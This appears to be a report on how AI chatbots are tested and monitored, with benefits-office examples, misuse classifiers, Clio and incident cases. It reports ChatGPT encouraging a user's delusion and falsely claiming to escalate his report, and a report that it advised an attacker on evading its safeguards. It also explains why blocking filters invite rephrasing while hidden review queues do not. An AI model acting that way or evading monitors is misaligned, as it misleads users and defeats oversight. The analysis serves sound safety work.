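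On every platform, the testers' prompts triggered safeguards such as refusals, the removal of information or the suspension of an account, but the testers got past them with common techniques. A company that counted only how often its safeguards were triggered could have recorded these conversations as successes. Repeated attempts can also get past a filter with high recall. If it catches 95% of harmful messages and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

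GAO's tests show that the protection can fail, but not how often it fails or how much danger this adds. The chatbots assembled information that wasn't new, but they did in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Nobody carried out an attack, and GAO's staff had the time and patience to keep trying to get past the protection.

### What are benchmarks good for?

Benchmarks can reliably separate very safe models from very unsafe ones. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest of the 13 models, whichever prompts and scorer they used (they left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguished the models). Two models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle were less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine places.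 A buyer can therefore use a benchmark to rule out a very unsafe model, but a small difference in scores isn't a good reason to choose one ordinary model over another.

Benchmarks can also show when a new version is worse than the old one. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on OpenAI's difficult prompts about minors rose from 0.9% to 8.7%, and failures in use rose from 2.4 to 9.4 per 100,000 replies. Failures also rose both on the prompts and in use for hate, harassment and violence. In four other categories, failures rose on the prompts but fell in use, though in one of them the fall was marginal. A worse score is a good reason to investigate before release, even if it often turns out to be a false alarm.

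Tests for known risks are therefore more valuable than a reader might conclude from the 81% figure. In response to the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, and it can run them on every later version. For the most severe dangers, such as help with weapons, there is also no acceptable alternative to testing before release.

### Has anyone linked scores to recorded harm?

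No published study appears to compare benchmark or filter scores with later incidents, complaints or injuries. The available evidence covers parts of the question.

Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which cites these figures, argues that they are severe underestimates. The rise doesn't show that AI systems became less safe, because many more people were using them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insurance, found that use was growing substantially faster than its own index of incidents. But that index combines harms with attempts that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits, so this doesn't show that the risk per user fell either.

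*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA, which collects voluntary reports about flight safety, warns against using them to estimate how often problems occur in total. Voluntary reports about AI have the same weakness, because a popular or controversial product will probably attract more reports than an obscure one that does the same damage.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes experiments that reconstruct publicly reported incidents involving agents, then use matched controls to test whether the suspected causes contributed. Such experiments could help developers choose better tests, but they can't show whether models with higher safety scores cause fewer incidents, because they start only with cases in which something went wrong.

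To show that better safety scores mean less harm, a study would need scores recorded before release, the number of people who used each version, and outcomes that someone other than the developer recorded in the same way for every product. Researchers would need about 29 models to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between scores and rates of harm. If one user in 100,000 suffered serious harm each month, they would need about 4.7 million users on each version for a month to show that a new version had halved the rate. OpenAI has enough users for this, but most developers do not.

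Comparing harm across products could be misleading, because different products attract different people. Developers could avoid this problem with the A/B tests they already run, which assign users to versions at random. They would need to track what happens to those users instead of asking which answers they like. For a guardrail filter, researchers could compare what happens after messages that score just above and just below the blocking threshold. These messages are nearly alike, but the filter blocks one group and lets the other through.

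A benefits office would be a good place to try this because it already records late reports and overpayments. With users' consent, it could check whether people whose questions about unreported earnings were narrowly blocked took longer to report the money and built up larger debts than those whose questions were narrowly allowed.

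## How is a deployed system monitored?

A benefits office can compare blocked questions with later debts only if it has kept records of both. Most monitoring is limited to what operators can already see, such as applications, flags, conversations and complaints. Operators try to infer from these whether the system is treating people badly.

Rao and colleagues at NIST divide this work into six categories:

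- **Functionality monitoring** checks whether the system still works as intended. For a benefits chatbot, this could mean tracking the share of wrong answers.
- **Operational monitoring** checks whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service, for example by recording delays and outages.
- **Human factors monitoring** examines how people and the system interact, including whether its output is clear and useful to them.
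- **Security monitoring** looks for attacks, misuse and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.
- **Compliance monitoring** checks the system against laws, standards and the operator's own rules.
- **Large-scale impacts monitoring** covers wide downstream effects, such as whether the system makes people's lives better.

Fairness has no category of its own. A difference in how often the system wrongly flags men and women could come under functionality, compliance or large-scale impacts, so an office that assigns each category to a different team could easily end up with no team checking it. Methods for monitoring fairness are also less developed. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications and found that tools for tracking performance and drift are more mature than those for the responsible use of models.

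### Have the applicants changed?

An operator may wait months to learn whether a model's decision was right, but can examine the inputs on the first day. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the same inputs should now lead to a different result. They use "label drift" for a change in the mix of the model's predictions.

A common measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit-scoring models. The operator divides a variable into bands and compares each band's share of the training data with its share of live cases:

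PSI = sum over all bands of (live share − training share) × ln(live share ÷ training share)

Here is an invented example for a model that, like Amsterdam's, uses the number of addresses at which an applicant has registered:

| Registered addresses | Training data | Live applications | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| Two | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Three or more | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |

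The total is 0.12. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is unimportant, one between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and one above 0.25 requires action. These cut-offs are not adjusted for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 live applications, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.09.

A high PSI doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate, since the change may involve a variable that hardly affects its decisions. The model can also become less accurate while the PSI stays low. If the government changes the rules on savings, for example, the correct decisions may change while the applicants look exactly as before.

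Operators can apply the same formula to the model's scores, or watch how many cases it flags. Amsterdam's model flagged 26% of applications in its pilot, whereas caseworkers had flagged about 7%. Officials could have noticed this within weeks, before they had any investigation results.

### Are the errors fairly distributed?

Once outcomes are known, the operator can calculate precision, recall and the false positive rate for each group. But as Rao and colleagues note, the correct outcomes often arrive late, cost a lot to establish or never become available. Late outcomes can distort the comparison, because simple cases usually close first. An office should therefore compare people who applied in the same month, and wait until nearly all of their cases have closed.

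The harder problem, as in Amsterdam's pilot, is finding out what the model missed. The office can estimate this by also investigating a random sample of unflagged applications. Suppose it checks one in ten:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged and really incorrect | 100 | 50 |
| Unflagged applications checked | 180 | 90 |
| Incorrect ones among those checked | 4 | 5 |
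| Estimated total missed | 40 | 50 |
| Estimated recall | 71% | 50% |

The model flagged 10% of each group, and half of the flags were correct in both, so an office that examined only the flags would see no difference. The sample suggests that the model misses far more incorrect claims in group B, but this rests on nine cases. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 50% to 90% for group A and from 31% to 75% for group B, so the office would need a much larger sample to be sure of the gap. It would also have to investigate many people it had no reason to suspect, which is a burden on them.

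### When is a run of errors more than bad luck?

The number of errors varies from week to week, and a control chart helps staff decide when to react. Factories have used such charts for about a century. Suppose an office checks 100 decisions about single parents each week and normally finds 10 wrong. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3. A basic chart raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from 10, so above 19 or below 1.

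This works well for a sudden failure but poorly for a slow one. If the true error rate rose from 10% to 14%, the weekly count would exceed 19 only about 6% of the time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better for this because it adds up small excesses:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's errors − 12)

The 12 is halfway between the normal 10 errors and the 14 that the office wants to detect. Suppose the office also sets an alarm level of 12 for the total, and the next six weeks bring 13, 15, 12, 16, 14 and 17 errors. The total is then 1, 4, 4, 8, 10 and 15, so the alarm sounds in the sixth week, although no single week came near the basic chart's limit. On average, the chart would take six or seven weeks to detect a rise of this size. A lower alarm level would shorten the wait but produce more false alarms.

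To monitor fairness, the office needs a separate chart for each group. Small groups have fewer decisions to check, so their charts take longer to detect the same rise. Each extra chart also adds false alarms.

### Classifiers that read the logs

A chatbot's answers can seldom be checked against a clear outcome, such as the result of an investigation, so people or software have to read the conversations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists methods including classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Staff may then review what these systems flag, and OpenAI can warn users, restrict what they share or close their accounts.

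*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusual method that Anthropic added that year. After each reply, the software sends Claude a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

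On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Because the standard is another classifier and not human judgment, the 78% and 94% figures don't quite measure recall, and they leave out harm that both systems missed. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

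As with guardrail filters, when misuse is rare, a false positive rate of 1% makes most flags wrong. One remedy is to count flags per account, since a single flag may well be a mistake but ten in a day are much less likely to be. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. In one case, this uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

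The same article explains why Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block replies. When it was tested as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker knows at once that the attempt failed and can rephrase it. An attacker who receives a normal reply doesn't know that the conversation has gone into a queue. The drawback is that queuing the conversation doesn't stop the reply from reaching the attacker.

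Account review can also be unfair. Someone who writes crime novels or works in computer security could be falsely flagged many times for the same reason, so repeated flags are weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if the errors were independent.

### How Clio groups conversations

Classifiers look for harms that someone has already defined. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an Anthropic system for finding patterns that nobody thought to look for. It works in five steps:

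1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into an embedding and groups summaries with similar embeddings.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The software arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or safety score.

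To test Clio, researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the software also discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. This does not mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

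For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic found one large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Even a perfect classifier of individual conversations would have missed the operation, because no single conversation broke the rules.

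Clio can also check the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The correlation was 0.71, and the disagreements showed where the classifiers erred. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain many personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. Classifiers on a benefits service might similarly flag people who describe their income and family in detail.

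Clio looks for groups of conversations, so it is of little use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A map with no worrying groups doesn't rule out misuse. Clio also can't show what people did after the conversation.

Clio leaves out conversations from certain business customers because Anthropic has agreed to keep no record of them. Developers are now trying to close this gap. In November 2026, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Anthropic began a public test of a system that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. In August, OpenAI had announced its own system for detecting misuse while protecting customers' data, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026).

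### What the published counts leave out

The largest published numbers concern enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children, and 84% of these came from matching files against known abuse images.

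The appeals don't show what share of bans were wrong. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but only 0.4% of all bans were reversed. The true share of wrongful bans could be lower than 11%, if people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and higher than 0.4%, since many wrongly banned people probably never appealed. The bans also cover breaches that have little to do with harm, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. Nobody can calculate recall either without knowing how many harmful accounts stayed open.

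According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk to others, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

User reports can reveal faults that no classifier covers, but they come from an unrepresentative group. Participants in the NIST workshops warned Rao and colleagues that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Other users don't know they can complain, or that the answer they got was wrong.

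Incident databases collect cases from many products. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run one, with different criteria for what to include. Developers can search them for failures that might also affect their own product. But the entries depend heavily on news coverage, so the databases can easily miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people, such as a chatbot error that costs 10,000 households £20 each.

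### How many conversations would people have to read?

Reading a random sample avoids most of these biases because every conversation has the same chance of selection. But serious harm is rare, so a sample can miss it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random conversations contain no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, the same limit applied earlier to GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak record.

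To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would therefore have to read 300,000 conversations and find no harmful ones. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time for a year. If they found a single harmful conversation, they would need to read about 474,000 to support the same claim. If they recognised only 80% of harmful conversations, they would need to read 375,000 even if they found none.

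Operators can save effort by reading more of the conversations that a classifier has flagged, but most of the uncertainty about how many conversations are harmful comes from the unflagged ones. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 conversations out of a million. Staff read 1,000 flagged conversations and find 80 harmful, which implies about 800 among all those flagged. They also read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find none harmful. The upper limit on the harmful rate in that group is then 0.3%, which still allows up to 2,970 harmful conversations among the 990,000 unflagged.

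### Estimating prevalence with an imperfect detector

An alternative is to run a detector on everything and correct for its mistakes. Flags come from harmful conversations that the detector catches and harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

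prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a 1.0% false positive rate and 95% recall flags 1.1% of conversations. The estimated prevalence is (1.1 − 1.0) ÷ (95 − 1.0), or about 0.11%, a tenth of the flag rate. The estimate falls to zero if the false positive rate is actually 1.1%, and doubles to 0.21% if it is 0.9%.

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the detector's false positive rate can make the problem appear to double or disappear. To measure that rate to within a tenth of a point, the operator would need to test the detector on about 38,000 recent, harmless conversations typical of live traffic.

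Changes in prevalence over time are easier to estimate. If the flag rate rises from 1.1% to 1.2% and the detector's error rates have stayed the same, prevalence has risen by about 0.11 points, whichever of those three false positive rates is correct. But the harmless traffic may also have changed. For example, a new television series about a poisoning could cause more false alarms without any rise in misuse.

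*Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as bias monitors, shows how wrong uncorrected estimates can be. The researchers collected texts about homelessness from social media, news reports and council meetings in ten US cities. Trained annotators labelled 1,698 of them using 16 categories, and six language models then labelled the same texts. The researchers compared how common each category was in the models' labels and in the annotators' labels.

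In the four categories with published results for each model, the models' estimates were off by 0 to 62 percentage points. Every model overestimated opposition to local shelters and housing, by 2.4 to 27.4 points, and underestimated the frequency of factual claims, by 1.2 to 61.9 points. A city that relied on these estimates would have thought its residents were more hostile and less interested in evidence than they were. The models seem to have classified questions and any mention of housing as opposition.

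This was hard to predict from F1 scores. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, averaged 0.32, but Qwen's error on local opposition was about seven times GPT-4.1's. A total can also be correct when most of the individual labels are wrong, because false alarms and misses can cancel out. Phi-4 Mini's estimate for harmful generalisations matched the annotators', although its average F1 score was at most 0.23.

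The texts in this study were written for the public, not for a chatbot, so the errors may be larger or smaller when monitoring a chatbot. Karr and colleagues recommend regularly comparing the monitor's totals with a fresh set of human labels, which should help there too.

### A comparison of tests with live traffic

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. It warns that these estimates could change materially as its methods improve, but doesn't give the detector's error rates. If the estimates aren't corrected for detector errors, a false positive rate of 0.07% would be enough to produce the entire psychosis and mania figure, even if no user showed such signs.

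The same announcement allows a rare comparison between test results and monitoring. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, and it measured undesired replies both in a set of difficult test conversations and in live use. The reductions in undesired replies on the test are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

| Subject | Undesired replies in the test | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in live use |
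|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test correctly predicted an improvement in all three subjects. Its estimate of the gain was close for self-harm but too high for the other two. The test agreed with live results better than OpenAI's difficult prompts did in the comparisons by Williams and colleagues, but the update targeted these three subjects, and OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model, score the test and judge the live replies. Any error in the guidelines would therefore affect all three steps. Even the clinicians OpenAI asked to rate replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

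## What does monitoring miss, and when does it act too late?

Monitoring can fail because the operator never sees a harm, or because the operator gets a warning and doesn't act on it in time. A benefits office that never learns whom it wrongly turned away needs better records, but an office with a thousand unread alerts needs more staff or a clearer rule about who responds, because collecting more data would only add to the backlog.

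### Outcomes that come late or never

A benefits office may pay a claim in January and discover only at the next annual review that the amount was wrong. Suppose a rule change causes its model to make 50 extra mistakes a month, and each takes six months to discover. The model will have made about 300 extra mistakes before the first appears in the office's figures.

Other outcomes never come to light. If the office investigates only the claims that its model flags, it learns nothing about the rest. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 claims and investigators find that 60 of the 100 are incorrect. Precision is 60%, but recall could be almost anything:

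| Incorrect claims among the 900 unflagged | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 240 | 20% |
| 900 | 6% |

The office's records fit all four rows equally well.

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a new model is better than the old one. Suppose the office runs a new model on the same 1,000 claims, and it also flags 100. The old model had flagged 70 of these, and investigators found that 50 of those 70 were incorrect. An analyst who used only the known outcomes would calculate a precision of 71% and recommend the new model. But nobody has investigated the other 30 claims, so the new model's true precision could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, which means it could be lower than the old model's 60%.

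Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime only if the judge releases them. Their partial solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others with similar defendants. They start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because outcomes are known for most of those judges' cases. They then use a model to select more of these defendants for detention until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compare the crime rates. A benefits office could start in the same way with the official who investigates the most claims. It would still learn nothing about the claims this official doesn't investigate, which is why a random sample of unflagged claims is valuable.

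### Predictions that change what happens

A model's predictions can also affect the data that staff later use to judge it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, of which 10% are incorrect. In the first year, the office happens to investigate 120 claims in the north and 80 in the south, and finds 12 and 8 errors. If it divides the next year's 200 investigations in proportion to the errors found, the split will again be 120 and 80. Every year the north will seem to produce 50% more errors, although both districts have the same number.

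In this example, staff could spot the mistake by dividing the errors by the investigations, which gives 10% for both districts. The mistake would be harder to spot if the office stopped investigating the south altogether. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that a similar loop in predictive policing could keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the real crime rates were.

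Predictions can also prevent the outcome they forecast. Suppose a model flags 100 claimants as likely to miss a reporting deadline, and 70 of them would miss it without a reminder. The office sends all 100 a reminder, and only 20 miss the deadline. The model's recorded precision is then 20%, so a manager might well switch it off even though it had prevented 50 missed deadlines. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to cases where a prediction influences its own target. The office could measure the effect by withholding reminders from a few flagged claimants chosen at random, but some of them would then miss a deadline that a reminder could have helped them meet.

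### People and uses outside the operator's view

Monitoring can miss problems in small groups because there are too few cases to detect them. Suppose the model's error rate for single fathers rises from 10% to 20%, and the office can check five of their cases a month. The office would need about 85 cases, or 17 months of checks, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change with the usual statistical test. Combining the fathers with all other single parents would provide enough cases sooner but could hide the problem in the larger group's average. Amsterdam's adviser had a similar worry about women with a migration background.

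A developer can see even less when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, because the software doesn't have to send anything back. The developer may know how many times people have downloaded it, but will usually hear about misuse only if a researcher, a journalist or the police discover it. Someone who wants to avoid monitoring can choose such a model, so a fall in detected misuse on a hosted service may partly mean that the misuse has moved elsewhere.

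Information is also scattered when the developer hosts the model. A company that builds a benefits chatbot on someone else's model may hold the conversations, while the benefits office holds the debt records and the model's developer has neither. Rao and colleagues identified this kind of fragmentation through NIST's workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless the customer monitors that use and shares the results. Employers have a similar problem when staff ask an AI service work questions through personal accounts or devices.

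Privacy law and contracts can prevent companies from combining these records. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a developer may have promised business customers not to share their information. Removing names is not always enough, because the times and details of a person's activity can still identify them.

Participants in the workshops also complained that they had no agreed standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. Some weren't sure whether to report a model's bad behaviour to the same place as a security flaw. The barriers Rao and colleagues list include the cost of monitoring, the difficulty of hiring and training qualified staff, and competitive pressure. These are anonymous opinions from spring 2025, so they show what worries practitioners but not how common each problem is.

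### What reports on medical devices leave out

Medicine has a longer record of collecting reports of harm from AI products. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found fewer than 1,000 reports for more than 800 devices, and a handful of products accounted for most of the reports.

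Babic and colleagues concluded that the reporting system can't properly assess whether so few reports mean the devices are very safe. It collects reports of separate events and classifies them as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. A model that gradually becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from its training data may never produce an event that anyone would report. If the software misses a tumour and the doctor agrees with it, the doctor may not realise there is anything to report.

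An earlier study suggests that how people use a device deserves particular attention. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety reports about machine-learning devices and found that 93% concerned the device itself, mostly the data going into it. Only 7% concerned how people used it, but these were about four times as likely to involve actual harm. A monitor that examines only the model's output would probably miss most of these problems with use.

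Branden Lee and colleagues later looked at recalls, in which a manufacturer withdraws or corrects a product. They reported in August 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled 182 times in total, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's authorisation, so real use quickly exposed some faults that the checks before release had missed. But a recall also depends on somebody noticing a fault, so the other 890 devices may have faults too.

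### Warnings that lead nowhere

One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring detected an anomaly. Without such a plan, an operator can fail to act even when it has enough evidence.

Monitoring sometimes misses harm because nobody is looking for it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

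The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August (Associated Press, 2025). Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. It also alleges that the flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

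These are claims in a lawsuit, and OpenAI denies responsibility for the alleged harm. PolitiFact reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and that he had broken its terms of use. If the family's figures are right, the monitoring did detect the problem. A simple count of flags per account would have shown the increase, but someone also had to be responsible for reading the count and deciding what to do.

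A user can also believe that they have raised an alarm when they haven't. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, the chatbot replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, calls this a false promise. He also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This shows that software could detect the problem, but not whether OpenAI was running those tools on the conversation at the time.

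Real reports may not get an answer either. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, describes testing OpenAI's reporting channel with examples of harmful content. Staff may have read some of those reports without replying, but a user who hears nothing has little reason to send another.

### Too few people to read the chats

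Even when software finds the right conversations, a person may still have to read them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to review millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for possible suicidal planning or intent to 900 million weekly users and gets more than 1.35 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, the work would take roughly 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time staff. OpenAI could reduce this by having software sort the cases by urgency, but a sorting mistake could leave an urgent conversation at the bottom of the queue.

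Speed matters as much as the number of cases read. Suppose a team can review 1,000 conversations a day and software sends it 1,100. The team will read 91% of what it receives, which might look good, but after 30 days it will have 3,000 unread conversations. If it reads them in order, a new one will wait about three days, and even a correct decision will come too late to help someone in immediate danger.

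### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that investigators found the attacker had made threats on ChatGPT. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's account about eight months earlier, in June 2025, for misuse connected with violence. The company had considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its standard of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to alert the police.

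By this description, the monitoring worked up to the last step. Software and staff identified the account, and the company closed it. But banning an account doesn't stop its user from opening another, and OpenAI later said that the attacker had done so.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges the company failed to warn police after flagging the conversations and hasn't delivered the safety reforms it promised afterwards. Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone is for the court to decide. No one knows whether a warning would have prevented the attack, since that depends on what the police would have done and what the law allowed.

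The case also looks clearer in hindsight than it could have in June 2025. To judge the decision fairly, an outsider would need to know what the conversations contained and how many other people had written similar things without hurting anyone. A standard low enough to include this account would also have sent police to some of those people.

Much of this evidence has been slow to come out. In October 2026, the Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* reported that OpenAI was contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents. OpenAI has since lost an attempt to keep the attacker's ChatGPT conversations secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The same article mentions a September report in Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get around its own safeguards.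 If the conversations confirm this, the guardrails failed as well as the decision about the police.

### Did alerts to parents work?

An automatic alert avoids the wait for a company to decide whether to call the police. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, with alerts meant to tell parents if their child is at risk of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about technology, published its tests of the product that October. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that the researchers used more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after.

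Common Sense Media found that some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play. But the alerts and the support for teenagers in crisis did not work as intended, and some serious conversations about mental health set off no alert. The chatbot still talked "like a friend" to teenagers who treated it as a person, although OpenAI had promised to stop it suggesting that it had feelings for them. The group called the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it was safe for teenagers.

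OpenAI disputes the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". If so, the missing alerts would be weak evidence about the finished system. Comparing the time of each test with when the controls became active on that account should easily settle the dispute. The objection applies less to the chatbot's friendly manner, which doesn't depend on an alert reaching a parent. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, so it is criticizing one of its own funders.

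Even if the findings are correct, they establish only that alerts can fail. The test conversations were written to require an alert, so they cannot show how often the system would alarm the parents of a teenager who was writing a sad story or worrying about a friend. A family needs to know how often the system misses real danger and how often it raises a false alarm to judge the alerts. Common Sense Media's main concern was that the product could give parents "false confidence". A parent who expects a warning may take silence as a sign that all is well, and so may pay less attention than one who was never offered alerts.

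### The case against watching more closely

More surveillance and automatic reporting can harm users, though they may seem the obvious remedy after a death. When few users are in danger, even an accurate system will raise many false alarms. A needless hotline number takes a moment of the user's time, but a needless police visit can frighten or humiliate them, and can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. An alert to a parent can also put a child at risk if the parent is abusive or the conversation reveals something the child has good reason to keep private.

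Privacy is a separate objection, because it applies even when every alarm is correct. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and relationships that they may have discussed with nobody else. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. These readers were not looking for people in danger, but users may not much care why a stranger is reading their conversations. Records kept for safety can also leak, or end up in court in a case unrelated to safety.

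OpenAI has handled the risk of self-harm differently from threats to others. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the chatbot directed people with suicidal intent to crisis hotlines but that the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Threats to other people could lead to a referral. The distinction is defensible, since a person who threatens others endangers people who have no say in the matter, but it means that OpenAI could know about a serious risk to a user and leave it to that user to seek help.

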